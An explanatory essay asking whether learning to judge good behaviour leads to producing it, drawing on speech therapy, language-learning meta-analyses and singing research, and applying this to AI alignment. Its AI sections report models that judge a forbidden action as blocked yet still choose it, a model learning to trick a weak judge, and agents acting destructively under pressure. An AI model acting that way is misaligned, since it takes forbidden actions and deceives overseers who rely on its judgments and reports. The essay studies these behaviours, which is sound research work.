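# Does learning to judge good behaviour make a model produce it?

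## What it means to judge well, to produce well, and for one to lead to the other

Judging well means telling better examples of something from worse ones, as a music critic does with performances. Producing well means making good examples oneself, as a skilled violinist does by playing. Speech therapists, language teachers and moral educators have long asked whether learning to judge helps a learner to produce. The question now has practical importance in artificial intelligence too, because developers shape language models (programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT) largely through judgments of what the models write.

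Sometimes the judging is flawless and the producing does not follow. Violanti, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy*, followed sixteen Brazilian children who had trouble acquiring speech sounds and who confused the Portuguese *l* with the tapped *r*, so that *caro* ("expensive") might come out as *calo* ("callus"). One of them was a six-year-old boy, P13 in the records. In his first session he listened to the therapist say thirty such words and named the sound correctly every time. He then said the words himself and reported which sound he had made, again without an error, though the therapists did offer cues where a child needed them. Before therapy he had pronounced 23 percent of the words correctly. After a course of up to sixteen sessions he pronounced 20 percent correctly. (Half the words contain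 *l* and half the tapped *r*, so a child who used one sound for everything would have scored 50.)

Language models show something similar. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, put three openly available models into a simulated workplace with a task, facts, rules and software tools. In one version of each scenario, the model judged a proposed action as ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action from a list. All three models sometimes correctly answered BLOCK but rated the forbidden action above the alternatives when choosing.

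The two failures look alike but probably have different causes. P13 seems to have lacked control of a tongue movement. The models did not lack a comparable ability, because picking a permitted tool takes no more skill than picking a forbidden one.

Transfer is improvement in one skill caused by training only the other. Judge-only training rewards or corrects learners only for their verdicts, never for what they produce. The Brazilian therapy drilled speaking as well as listening, so it was not judge-only. The group's average on the trained words rose from 57.5 to 74.7 percent, but this doesn't show how much the listening contributed.

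It also matters that the judging and the producing concern the same thing. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, could discuss their field fluently but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a test in which he and several others answered eight technical questions and various people marked the shuffled answers. Specialists in the field gave their fellow specialists an average of 27 points out of 32, Collins 25, and physicists from neighbouring fields 19. When Collins marked the answers, he also scored the specialists higher, giving them 23 points and the other physicists 13. Whether he was a judge who could not produce depends on the product, since he could both judge and give good answers in conversation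 but could only judge when the product was physics. Collins calls the ability to converse well about a field interactional expertise, and the ability to do its work, which he lacked, contributory expertise.

### Levels, order and transfer

People who ask whether judging and producing are linked may want to know whether good judges tend to be good producers (a correlation between levels), which skill appears first (order), or whether training one skill raises the other (transfer). Evidence on levels or order is often used to support a claim about transfer, but it is not enough on its own.

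In the Brazilian study, for example, Violanti and colleagues suggest that improvements in perception can help speech production. Their evidence is that the children judged better than they spoke (about 92 percent correct in the first session, against 57.5 percent for speaking before therapy) and that judging correlated with later speaking. But the correlations are around 0.1, so judging accounts for only roughly 1 percent of the variation in speaking. Nearly all the children judged so well that there was little variation to correlate. The boy with the lowest score for judging his own speech, 70 percent, finished therapy with every trained word correct, while P13, with a perfect score, finished last. The comparison between judging and speaking also slightly favours judging, since the therapists had explained and demonstrated the two sounds before they tested it. But speaking still lagged at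 the end of therapy, so good judging probably did come before good speaking in this group.

It does not hold for every child. In *Speech processing and production in two-year-old children acquiring isiXhosa*, Pascoe, Rossouw and colleagues (2016) tested two girls in Cape Town by having two toys "say" similar words and asking which toy had said a third. One girl got all twelve pairs right and pronounced 56 percent of the words she knew accurately. The other got only seven pairs right, close to chance, but pronounced 65 percent accurately. She could say *upheka* ("cook") correctly but failed to tell it from a similar-sounding word. Two toddlers playing an unfamiliar game are thin evidence, but they show that a child can pronounce words well and still score poorly on listening. Learning to produce sounds may even improve perception. *Early recognition of familiar word-forms as a function of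 production skills* reviews infant research that links growing skill in producing sounds to better perception of them.

An invented example shows the difference between correlation and transfer. Suppose four adults are learning a difficult foreign sound. For a month they receive judge-only training, in which they hear recordings, say which are correct, and are corrected only on those judgments. The figures are percentages correct.

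| Learner | Judging, before | Judging, after | Producing, before | Producing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 65 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 75 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Learners who judge better also produce better, with a correlation of 1 both before and after the month. Every learner is better at judging than at producing, but there is no transfer from one to the other. Perhaps exposure to the language has raised both skills, and D has lived abroad for years while A has just arrived. A teacher who saw only the two "before" columns might well prescribe listening drills, but these would improve only listening.

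Transfer can also occur in a group whose starting levels of judging and producing are unrelated. It would have occurred here, for example, if every learner's pronunciation had improved by ten points. But real learners often do better on a test the second time they take it, so a serious claim of transfer needs a comparison group that takes the same tests without the training.

### What connects the skills, and what keeps them apart

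Four things could decide whether better judging leads to better producing. The most obvious is whether both rely on the same representation of quality. If a learner uses one internal standard of a proper *r* for both hearing and pronouncing it, then learning to hear it better should also improve their pronunciation. There is no reason to expect this if the standards are separate.

The experiments of Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can hold the relevant information while choosing an action and still make little use of it. A representation shared between judging and producing helps only if production depends on it. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state while the model was giving verdicts, then applied it unchanged to the internal state while the model was choosing an action. The classifier still separated safe from unsafe cases, scoring between 0.76 and 0.88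 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Next they altered the internal state directly. A change that reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK moved the choice of action only 1 to 4 percent as far as an equally strong change designed to move the choice itself. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns the models' scored preferences among actions in a simulated setting.

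Producing something well also takes execution. Knowing what a backflip looks like does not give someone the strength or timing to do one, and P13's perfect ear was not enough to produce the tongue movement. Execution matters for written work too. Someone writing a long proof has to get every step right, whereas a reader can reject it after finding one bad step.

Monitoring is the application of judgement to one's own work, and it can fail in somebody who judges other people's work well. *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* describes a well-known puzzle in child speech, the child who says "fis" for "fish". When asked, he insists that he can hear the difference between the two forms in an adult's speech, and that he did not say the wrong one. Adults can also misjudge their own work. Collins gave his own answers 28 points where the specialists gave him 25. On one question,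 about why a detector might go underground, he was sure that the physicists had it wrong, but his own account was about ten years out of date. He had relied on the same outdated belief to write his answer and to judge theirs, so he could not discover the mistake by marking the answers, and only further inquiry revealed it. A language model that marks its own work runs the same risk.

Good monitoring is not sufficient for good behaviour either. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the reports became more accurate during training even as the model got better at tricking a weak judge with its main answers.

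The last thing that can fail is motive. A person may know what is right, be able to do it, notice that they are not doing it, and carry on because they gain more from the alternative. For a language model, "motive" can simply mean whatever training has made its choices respond to, without assuming it has feelings. In this sense, motive can fail in models too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Principled Under Pressure* that one small model took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five test scenarios, and did so less often without the scenario's pressure or incentive.

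Judge-only training works directly on the learner's representation of quality. It may also improve monitoring, if learners apply the sharper standard to their own work, but it has no obvious way to improve execution or motive. Transfer should therefore occur mainly in learners whose standard was poor to begin with, and very little in a case like P13's.

### Some machine-learning terms, and a route that needs no transfer

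A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating.

Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next fragment across a very large body of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the responses developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own responses, each response receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

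When a model produces responses, researchers call it a policy, often written π(*y* | *x*), which denotes the probability of response *y* given prompt *x*. A reward model is a separate model that learns to score responses, usually from comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two. A generator proposes an answer, and a verifier decides whether an answer is correct. One model can play both roles.

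Developers can train one model to judge behaviour and use its scores to train another to produce it, so neither model learns to produce by learning to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by a simulated robot. As the robot moved, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A reward model learned to predict those preferences, and the policy, the model controlling the robot, learned by reinforcement to do whatever the reward model scored highly. All three processes ran at the same time, so people were always comparing the robot's latest attempts. The robot learned the backflip with about an hour of human time.

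In this arrangement, judging backflips did not teach anyone to do one. The people were no better at backflips after the hour than before, the reward model can output only a score, and the policy learned by trying things and receiving rewards for them. Preference learning, which changes a policy using comparisons between responses, can therefore work very well without any transfer from judging to producing. The distinction is harder to see when one language model does both. Its developers may use its verdicts as rewards for its own outputs, which is called a self-evaluation loop, or they may train only its verdicts and hope that its behaviour follows. Only the second approach tests transfer, because the first trains the outputs directly.

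### Why the answer matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it rests on the idea that good behaviour is easier to recognise than to produce. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike notes that most computer scientists believe some mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), and that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Another of Leike's examples is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it takes about twelve, yet separate committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it. Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human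 Feedback* describes the same idea as the common theme of scalable oversight, the family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems are like that. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 62 percent of them, and even committees that agree can both be wrong. Leike also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine, and rewriting a piece of code may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

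The most serious exceptions may lie in alignment research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of safety tests shows about a model's real-world behaviour. Training on human approval then makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Leike, now at Anthropic, concedes part of this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), writing that current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and that work on hard, fuzzy tasks has made little progress.

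Even when good conduct is easy to recognise, a model still has to learn to produce it. Reinforcement learning teaches this by rewarding the conduct itself. Training a model to recognise or explain good conduct works only if what it learns transfers to its behaviour, and a high score on a test of moral judgement doesn't prove that it has. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which do well on such tests can still act destructively when they work as autonomous agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure.

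## Second-language speech: training the listening and testing the speaking

Adults learning a new language often cannot tell some of its sounds apart. Japanese does not contrast *r* and *l* as English does, so many Japanese speakers struggle to hear the difference between "lead" and "read", and they pronounce the two words alike. Since the early 1990s, speech researchers have trained such learners to hear the difference, and many have also recorded the learners' speech before and after the training. These studies test transfer in people more directly than work in any other field, because the learners practise only judging sounds and the researchers then measure how well they produce them.

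### How the training works

The usual method is high variability phonetic training. A learner hears a recorded word such as "lead", chooses between "lead" and "read", and finds out at once whether the choice was right. The recordings come from several talkers, and the sound appears in different positions and next to different vowels. Memorising one voice or word doesn't help much, so the learner has to find what separates *r* from *l* in all of them. Logan, Lively and Pisoni introduced the method in 1991, and their Japanese learners improved from 78.1 to 85.9 percent correct. Later courses have averaged about five hours over eleven sessions.

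To measure speaking, researchers record the learners saying words before and after the course. Native speakers listen to the recordings and choose which word they hear. If they pick the intended word more often in the later recordings, the learners' pronunciation has improved. In the pure form of the method, the learners do not speak during training, so it is judge-only.

Bradlow, Pisoni and colleagues (1997), in *Training Japanese listeners to identify English /r/ and /l/*, trained Japanese adults to identify the two sounds in recordings from five talkers, then tested their listening and speaking. Listening improved by about 16 percentage points and speaking by about 6. The two scores come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but speaking clearly improved less. Speaking also improved on words that were not in the training, and a follow-up by the same group found that the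 benefit lasted at least three months.

The correlation between individual learners' gains in listening and in speaking was only 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few learners. One would expect a stronger correlation if better hearing brings better speaking. Some learners improved only in listening, as Baese-Berk (2019) notes in *Interactions between speech perception and production during learning of novel phonemic categories*, and others improved only in speaking.

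### The pooled results

A meta-analysis of high variability training pooled the results of 31 reports published between 1991 and 2022. It left out courses in which speaking practice could not be separated from the listening. The reports cover 43 groups of learners, 17 of which had a control group that took the same tests but had no training or trained on other sounds. Most of the experiments were small, with an average of 17 participants.

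The experiments used different tests, so the researchers converted each gain into Hedges' *g*, which expresses it in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*after − *M*before) / *SD*

*M* is the group's average score and *SD* measures how widely the scores spread. *J* corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate effects slightly, and is about 0.95 for a group of 17. If there is a control group, the top of the fraction becomes the trained group's gain minus the control group's. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average learner rises to about the 69th percentile of the original group. Researchers in this field usually call a *g* of 0.4 small, 0.7 medium and 1.0 large.

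The table shows the speaking results next to the listening results, which come from an earlier meta-analysis of 78 studies of the same kind of training.

| Gain, in Hedges' *g* | Listening | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Before to after training | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Compared with a control group | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| On items from the training | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| On new items | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Before training to a delayed test | 0.98 | 0.26 |

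The comparison with control groups matters most. Its figure for speaking is higher than the uncontrolled one, even though removing the effect of taking the test twice should lower it. This is probably because only some of the experiments had control groups, so the two averages describe different sets of learners. Either way, training people to judge sounds improves how they say them on average, by perhaps half to two thirds as much as it improves their hearing.

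The result for new items makes this less impressive. A learner who had acquired a better general standard for *r* should be able to use it in any word. This roughly held in listening, where learners did as well on new words in new voices as on the old ones. In speaking, the gain fell from 0.61 on trained items to 0.20 on new ones (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.43). Percentage scores, which only some of the experiments reported, look a little better. They rose 10.6 points on trained items and 4.5 on new ones, and the smaller gain was still reliably above zero.

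A large gain on trained words could come from hearing them repeatedly rather than from judging them. Someone who has heard native speakers say "read" dozens of times may remember how it sounds and copy it. Comparison with an untrained group can't rule this out, because that group neither heard the recordings nor judged them. A better control group would hear the same recordings equally often without judging them.

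It is unclear how much of the gain in speaking fades after training. Ten experiments tested speaking again after an average of 1.4 months and found a gain of 0.26 over the starting point, about half of the 0.49 found immediately after training across all the experiments. Within those ten, the drop between the end of training and the later test was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, so part of the apparent decay may reflect smaller initial gains in these ten. Gains in listening lasted almost completely.

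In some courses, teachers also explained how the mouth makes the sound before learners practised judging it. The gain in speaking was 0.94 in those courses and 0.45 in the others. The explanation teaches production directly, so 0.45 is the better estimate of transfer. The kind of speaking test may matter too. The gain was 0.72 when learners read single words aloud, which lets them concentrate on the difficult sound, and 0.28 when they repeated a word after a delay, though the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. Thomson and Derwing found an improvement in delayed imitation but none when learners made up their own sentences, which is closer to what most people want from a pronunciation course.

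There are also signs that the published averages are too high. The less precise experiments, usually the small ones, tended to report larger gains, and a standard check for this pattern (Egger's test) was significant for both the before-and-after results and the comparisons with control groups. We would expect this pattern if small experiments with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The researchers thought the problem was not serious, because a method that estimates how many studies are missing added none, and because they calculated that it would take 1,726 further studies to cancel the before-and-after result and 224 to cancel the controlled one. But those two figures concern whether there is any effect, not how large it is, so they are less reassuring than they look. It is more reassuring that ten of the 31 reports were doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go missing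 when their results are unremarkable.

Sakai and Moorman (2017), in *Can perception training improve the production of second language phonemes?*, had already found similar average gains across 18 studies, 0.92 for listening and 0.54 for speaking. They used Cohen's *d*, which is the same measure without the small-sample correction. They accepted more kinds of training, including listening to a story and rating how native other students sounded in recordings. Half of their studies also appear in the later meta-analysis, so its similar result does not independently confirm theirs.

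### Why the gains of individual learners hardly correlate

The later meta-analysis also found a weak correlation like the one in the small 1997 experiment. Across 21 studies, the correlation between a learner's gain in listening and the same learner's gain in speaking averaged 0.09, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20. But people who heard the sounds better did tend to say them better, with a correlation of 0.41 before training and 0.33 after it. Shinohara and Iverson (2018) similarly describe better perceivers as tending to be better speakers among language learners in general, but the effects of laboratory training as more idiosyncratic.

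A third figure, 0.45, is the correlation across studies between average gains in listening and average gains in speaking. (Sakai and Moorman's figure was 0.31, and not significant.) But a well-designed course may improve both skills separately, which would be enough to make the averages rise together. The correlation between levels has a similar weakness, as the invented example of learners A to D shows. The 0.09 figure avoids both problems because it compares people who took the same course.

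The lack of correlation between gains in hearing and gains in speaking counts against the idea that speaking improves in proportion to hearing, but it does not show that transfer is absent. If the training improved everyone's pronunciation by the same six points, the trained group would show a clear benefit over the control group, but the gains would not be correlated.

Noise accounts for some of the weakness. A gain is the difference between two test scores, so it contains the errors of both. If the scores before and after are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is

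(*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

where *r* is the reliability of each test and *s* is the correlation between scores before and after. Take a respectable test with *r* = 0.8, and suppose *s* = 0.7. The reliability of the gain is then only 0.33. If this holds for both listening and speaking, a perfect relationship between the true gains would show up as a correlation of 0.33, and an observed 0.09 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. The inputs are made up, and the real ones are often unknown. Of the 23 experiments in which native speakers identified the learners' words, 13 did not report how well those listeners agreed. Still, noise of this size could hide a moderate relationship, though hardly a perfect one.

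Another suggested explanation is that the tests don't match. Researchers may test hearing by asking learners whether two sounds differ, but test speaking by asking native listeners to rate the learners' accents. This would weaken any correlation between hearing and speaking, including the one between levels. Levels still correlate at 0.3 to 0.4 on much the same tests, so the mismatch can't explain most of the difference.

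The limits of articulation are a more interesting explanation. To say an American *r*, the tongue has to narrow the vocal tract in two places, and speakers do this with several different tongue shapes. McAllister Byun and Tiede (2017), in *Perception-production relations in later development of American English rhotics*, point out that either hearing or motor skill can hold a particular child back. They describe an experiment by Shiller and Rochon in which children aged five to seven heard their own vowels altered and played back almost immediately as they spoke. Speakers usually adjust their speech to cancel out such a change. Children who had practised hearing differences along the altered dimension compensated more than before, while those who had practised hearing an unrelated contrast did not. The first group evidently already had the muscular control and had been limited by how well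 they heard the differences.

Terband and colleagues gave a similar task to children with a speech disorder, who failed to compensate and in one respect changed their speech in the wrong direction. These children may have heard the change but been unable to make the right correction. A language class may contain some students limited by their hearing and others, like the Brazilian boy P13, limited by their pronunciation. Gains in hearing and speaking would then correlate weakly across the class, even though better hearing had caused better speaking in some students. Children who understand words before they can say them, and some people who sing out of tune, may also be limited by production rather than hearing.

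### Does hearing have to come first?

James Flege's Speech Learning Model, published in 1995, became the most influential account of how listening and speaking are connected. In this model, learners first notice that a foreign sound differs from the nearest sound in their own language, then form a new mental category for it. With continued exposure, their pronunciation gradually comes to match the category. If a foreign sound seems too close to a native one, learners tend to absorb it into the native sound. According to the account of the model in *Embodied Speech*, they then recognise and pronounce it less well than a more distant sound.

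The model predicts that speaking will lag behind hearing, and longitudinal studies support this. Nagle followed learners of Spanish for a year and found that their perception of certain consonants improved before their production did. Casillas saw the same order during a seven-week immersion course. A lag could also help to explain the weak correlation between gains in listening and speaking, since a test on the last day of a course would come too early to catch the improvement in speaking. The later meta-analysis favours this explanation, but its own delayed-test results give little support for it. Speaking had slipped slightly by then, though a few weeks may be too short for it to catch up.

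Not everyone follows the predicted order. Sheldon and Strange reported in 1982 that people can learn to produce a sound before they learn to perceive it, and some of the Japanese learners in the 1997 experiment improved only in speaking. Flege and Bohn's *The Revised Speech Learning Model (SLM-r)* (2021) dropped the requirement that perception lead, and proposed that the two skills develop together and influence each other. This fits the mixed evidence better but is harder to refute, because it permits either skill to develop first. Neither version of the model depends on results from laboratory training, because Flege and Bohn mainly want to explain how a person's sound system reorganises over a lifetime of natural exposure, and five hours of choosing between "lead" and "read" is a small part of that.

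Rival theories hold that people perceive speech in terms of the mouth movements that produce it. If so, learning to hear *r* properly would involve learning something about how to make it, and the skill should carry over easily to speaking. The small, short-lived and word-specific gains in speaking fit poorly with the strongest versions of these theories.

### Training the mouth and testing the ear

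If the two skills influence each other, practice in speaking should also improve hearing. Suemitsu, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of speech perception following articulatory-target based production training*, tested this with seven Japanese men and the vowel in "cat", which Japanese lacks. They glued small sensors to each man's tongue and showed him its position on a screen, alongside a target position estimated from recordings of native speakers. Each man first moved his tongue towards the target in silence for five minutes, then said the vowel twenty times while watching the display. He never heard a native speaker say it during the training, which took less than fifteen minutes.

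Five of the seven moved closer to the native pronunciation. On average the group also became better at telling the vowel from its neighbours, as in "cat" and "cut", but showed no significant change in hearing a vowel pair that did not include it. The second pair is a useful check because the experiment had no control group, and general practice at the test should have helped with both. But the main result is fragile. With seven people, the reported statistic (*t* = −2.07) reaches the usual threshold only in a test that looks for improvement alone; a test that allowed for change in either direction would give a *p* of about 0.08. The two improvements also did not always occur together, since one man heard better afterwards without having pronounced the vowel better.

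Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Hattori taught Japanese speakers how to articulate *r* and *l*, and their pronunciation improved significantly but their perception did not change. Leather trained Dutch speakers to produce Mandarin tones and found that they could then perceive them. However, he used only one syllable and did not test perception beforehand, so the speakers may have been able to hear the tones from the start.

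Speaking during training can even interfere with learning to hear a contrast. Baese-Berk and Samuel (2016), in *Listeners beware*, trained Spanish speakers to distinguish "s" from "sh", using a series of nineteen syllables that changed gradually from "sa" to "sha". On each trial a learner heard two different syllables and then one of them again, and chose which it matched. Two groups heard the same recordings and received the same feedback, but one also had to repeat the last syllable aloud before answering. After two days, the group that only listened could tell apart syllables on either side of the boundary between the two sounds, while the group that spoke had not improved.

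Switching between tasks seems to be part of the trouble. When Baese-Berk and Samuel had learners name an unrelated letter on each trial instead of the syllable, learning suffered too, though less. People who already had some experience with the contrast also suffered less, but even they learned more by listening alone. In later experiments, reported in *Just give it time* (2022), Baese-Berk and Samuel lengthened the pause between hearing and speaking within a trial. The longer pause reduced and could even remove the harm from saying the syllable, but it did not change the harm from switching to an unrelated task.

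Baese-Berk's 2019 experiments used a pair of consonants that English speakers can pronounce but do not use to tell words apart. People who trained by listening alone improved in both hearing and speaking, so their listening practice carried over to speech. People who also spoke during training improved in speaking but not much in hearing, and people whose pronunciation varied most from one attempt to the next learned to hear the contrast least well. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Speech Variability*, had 35 Mandarin speakers practise both listening and speaking by imitating recorded Cantonese words for about six hours. Improvement in perceiving the tones did not always come with improvement in producing them.

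The disruption affects only some of what a language learner has to learn. Hopman and MacDonald found that adults who produced sentences while learning a new language understood its words and grammar better than adults who only practised comprehension. A grammatical rule is the same in speaking and listening, but for an unfamiliar consonant a beginner has to learn both the acoustic cue that identifies it and the tongue position that produces it.

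An obvious approach for teachers is to delay speaking practice until learners can hear the new sound. *A meta analysis of second language phonetic training* gives this some support. Across 65 studies, it found a larger average effect for listening practice than for speaking practice or a mixture, although the courses also differed in other ways. One argument for waiting is that beginners hear their own bad attempts, which distort the standard they are trying to learn. This is less convincing as a full explanation because Baese-Berk and Samuel's learners still heard their own attempts when given a few more seconds between listening and speaking, yet that longer pause could be enough to let them learn.

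## When judging and performing come apart: singing, drawing, sport and early language

Some of the Japanese adults who practised listening to *r* and *l* improved only in hearing them, and others only in saying them, but these changes were modest and came over a few weeks. Singing, sport and early childhood offer more extreme cases, in which a person has one skill and lacks the other. Psychologists call it a dissociation when someone does normally on one task and badly on a related one, and a double dissociation when other people show the reverse pattern.

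A double dissociation is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a weak correlation, which can also result from noisy tests or a group of people who all score about the same. Suppose Ann judges pitch better than Ben, but Ben sings better than Ann. If both skills depended on a single ability, and having more of it always improved both, Ann's judging would imply that she has more of it than Ben, while Ben's singing would imply that he has more than Ann. Both can't be true, so the two skills must depend on at least partly different things. Ann's results alone would not prove this, because singing might need more of the same ability than judging does. Similarly, someone with a weak heart may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both activities rely on the same heart.

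The argument assumes that the differences between Ann and Ben are real, but researchers who test many people and pick out the most unusual profiles will find some pairs with opposite strengths by chance. Two skills that rely on partly separate mechanisms may also still have much in common or influence each other, so a double dissociation does not rule out transfer between them.

### Hearing the right note and singing the wrong one

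Poor singing doesn't always come from poor hearing, although people often call bad singers tone-deaf. Pfordresher and Brown (2007) tested 79 students with no musical training, who heard four-note sequences in a synthesized voice and sang them back. Ten of them were off by more than a semitone on average, which is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. Forty of the students, including six of the ten poor singers, also heard pairs of tones and said whether the pitch had changed. The poor singers did as well as everyone else, and the correlation between accuracy in hearing and error in singing was −0.02. The eight students with the worst hearing for pitch, who needed a change of more than half a semitone to notice it, sang about as accurately as the rest.

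The problem with this experiment is that all six poor singers in the hearing test came from the first twenty students, who had to imitate a male voice, and five of the six were women. When one of these women came back and imitated a female voice, she no longer counted as a poor singer. Pfordresher and Brown therefore ran a second experiment with 45 new students and centred the notes on a pitch comfortable for each student. Seven still missed every other pitch by more than a semitone. They got 72 percent of the hearing trials right, while seven good singers got 79 percent. The difference is not significant, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of seven.

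The poor singers' muscles seemed to work, since the five who returned to slide their voices up and down covered nearly an octave, as good singers did. In the first experiment, the poor singers sang consistently sharp or consistently flat, and most made the steps between notes too small. Pfordresher and Brown concluded that such people can hear a pitch and move their voices, but turn the pitch they hear into the wrong vocal command.

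Failures of execution can therefore come from weak control of the muscles or from a faulty translation of the target into a movement. Hutchins and Peretz tried to separate these with an instrument they called a slider, as Hutchins and Moreno (2013), in *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production*, describe. Pressing a finger on a touch-sensitive strip produces a synthesized voice, so a person can match a pitch without singing. Hutchins and Peretz reasoned as follows:

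- People who match a pitch on the slider but not with their voice probably have trouble controlling the voice. About 20 percent of the singers did.
- People who can use the slider and can also sing in tune with a recording of themselves, but not with a synthesized voice, probably have trouble with translation. This was about 35 percent.
- People who fail with both the slider and the voice probably have trouble hearing pitch. This was only about 5 percent.

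The 35 percent figure is the most debatable. The slider sounded like the synthesized target, so people using it never had to compare pitches across two different-sounding voices. Some of them may have found that comparison difficult, and it depends partly on hearing. Hearing also mattered to some extent for the group as a whole, since slider accuracy and singing accuracy correlated at about 0.4 among non-musicians.

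Tempo also affects how accurately people sing. In *Singing proficiency in the general population* (2007), Dalla Bella, Giguère and Peretz had fifteen non-musicians sing a song again at a slow tempo, and most were then as accurate as professionals. Two still made many pitch errors, although their pitch perception was unimpaired.

If most singers are limited by execution, training their hearing should not help them much. Zarate and colleagues trained people to hear very small changes of pitch in specially written melodies. Their hearing improved, but they got no better at singing the same small changes. Other measurements that Hutchins and Moreno report suggest why. Non-musicians reliably notice a difference of half a semitone between two real voices, and of about a third of a semitone between two synthesized ones. Yet in one study, more than half the participants sang notes that varied with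 a standard deviation of over a semitone. People could already hear errors much smaller than the ones they made when singing, so learning to hear even smaller ones did little to improve their singing.

People also misjudge whether they can sing. Of 1,105 students whom Pfordresher and Brown surveyed, 59 percent said they could not imitate a melody, but only 10 to 15 percent failed when tested. For the later part of the first experiment, the researchers recruited students who said they couldn't imitate a melody, and found no more poor singers than before.

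### Singing a difference one cannot hear

People who are tone-deaf have congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music despite normal hearing and no obvious trouble with language. Loui, Guenther and colleagues, in *Action–perception mismatch in tone-deafness* (2008), played pairs of tones to tone-deaf people and a comparison group, about a dozen people in all. After each pair, the listeners hummed the two tones and then said whether the second was higher or lower. The tone-deaf listeners' verbal answers were no better than guesses, but their humming went in the right direction more often than chance, and not reliably less often than the comparison group's. Each person hummed and judged the same pair of tones, so a mismatch between different tests cannot explain the result.

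Loui and colleagues then measured how large a pitch difference three people from each group needed to judge its direction and to hum it. The three tone-deaf people needed about 36 hertz (more than a semitone at that pitch) to say which tone was higher, but only 12 to hum in the right direction. The other three needed 2.0 hertz to judge and 2.5 to hum. So the tone-deaf people could hum differences too small for them to judge, but they still needed a difference about five times as large as people with normal pitch perception did. They had kept a sense of whether pitch rose or fell, but they still sang out of tune. Loui, Alsop and Schlaug later found the same mismatch in another study.

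*Perceptual pitch deficits coexist with pitch production difficulties in music* describes Mandarin speakers with amusia who reproduced even the direction of musical pitch less accurately than a comparison group. But their imitations of the tones that distinguish Mandarin words were perfectly intelligible, as were those of speakers who had trouble telling those tones apart. Through a lifetime of talking, they may have learned to produce pitch patterns that they could not reliably judge.

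Information about pitch can evidently affect a person's singing without affecting their conscious judgement. When researchers shift the pitch of the voice that singers hear, the singers automatically adjust in the opposite direction, just as speakers compensate when they hear their own vowels altered. Hutchins and Peretz found that some people with amusia do this even for a shift of a quarter of a semitone, and Hafke found that trained singers do it for shifts too small for them to notice. Hutchins and Moreno therefore propose that the brain encodes a vocal sound in two ways, as a symbol for making judgements and as a plan for the voice. The symbol can influence the plan, which would account for the moderate correlation between hearing and singing, but the plan can also form without it. On this view, judge-only training improves the symbol, which singing can bypass. The proposal's weakness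 is that it could fit almost any set of results, because the strength of each encoding depends on the task and the listener's intentions.

*Dissociation of tone merger and congenital amusia in Hong Kong Cantonese* compares two groups of speakers without amusia: some who hear the difference between two tones but do not produce it, and others who produce a difference they do not hear. The first group had trouble with tones 2 and 5 and the second with tones 4 and 6, so this may not be a true double dissociation between hearing and producing tones. Tones 2 and 5 may be hard to pronounce differently, and tones 4 and 6 hard to tell apart by ear. Only finding both patterns on the same pair of tones would rule this out.

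### Children who understand more than they say, or less

In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who said "fis" for "fish" but rejected "fis" when an adult said it. But phoneticians who measure recordings of young children sometimes find small, consistent differences between sounds that adults hear as identical. Such a child may be making the distinction too faintly for others to notice, and if so, his problem is less severe than it seems.

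Petra Hendriks, a linguist at Groningen, has studied cases in which children use a form correctly before they interpret it correctly. In the best-known example, many five-year-olds accept "the elephant is hitting him" as a description of a picture in which an elephant is hitting itself, yet children of that age generally use "him" and "himself" correctly when they speak. According to Hendriks, listening takes an extra step here. The listener has to realise that a speaker who meant the elephant itself would have said "himself", whereas the speaker only has to choose the word that fits the meaning. Judging can therefore be harder than producing, which counts against any general rule that good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

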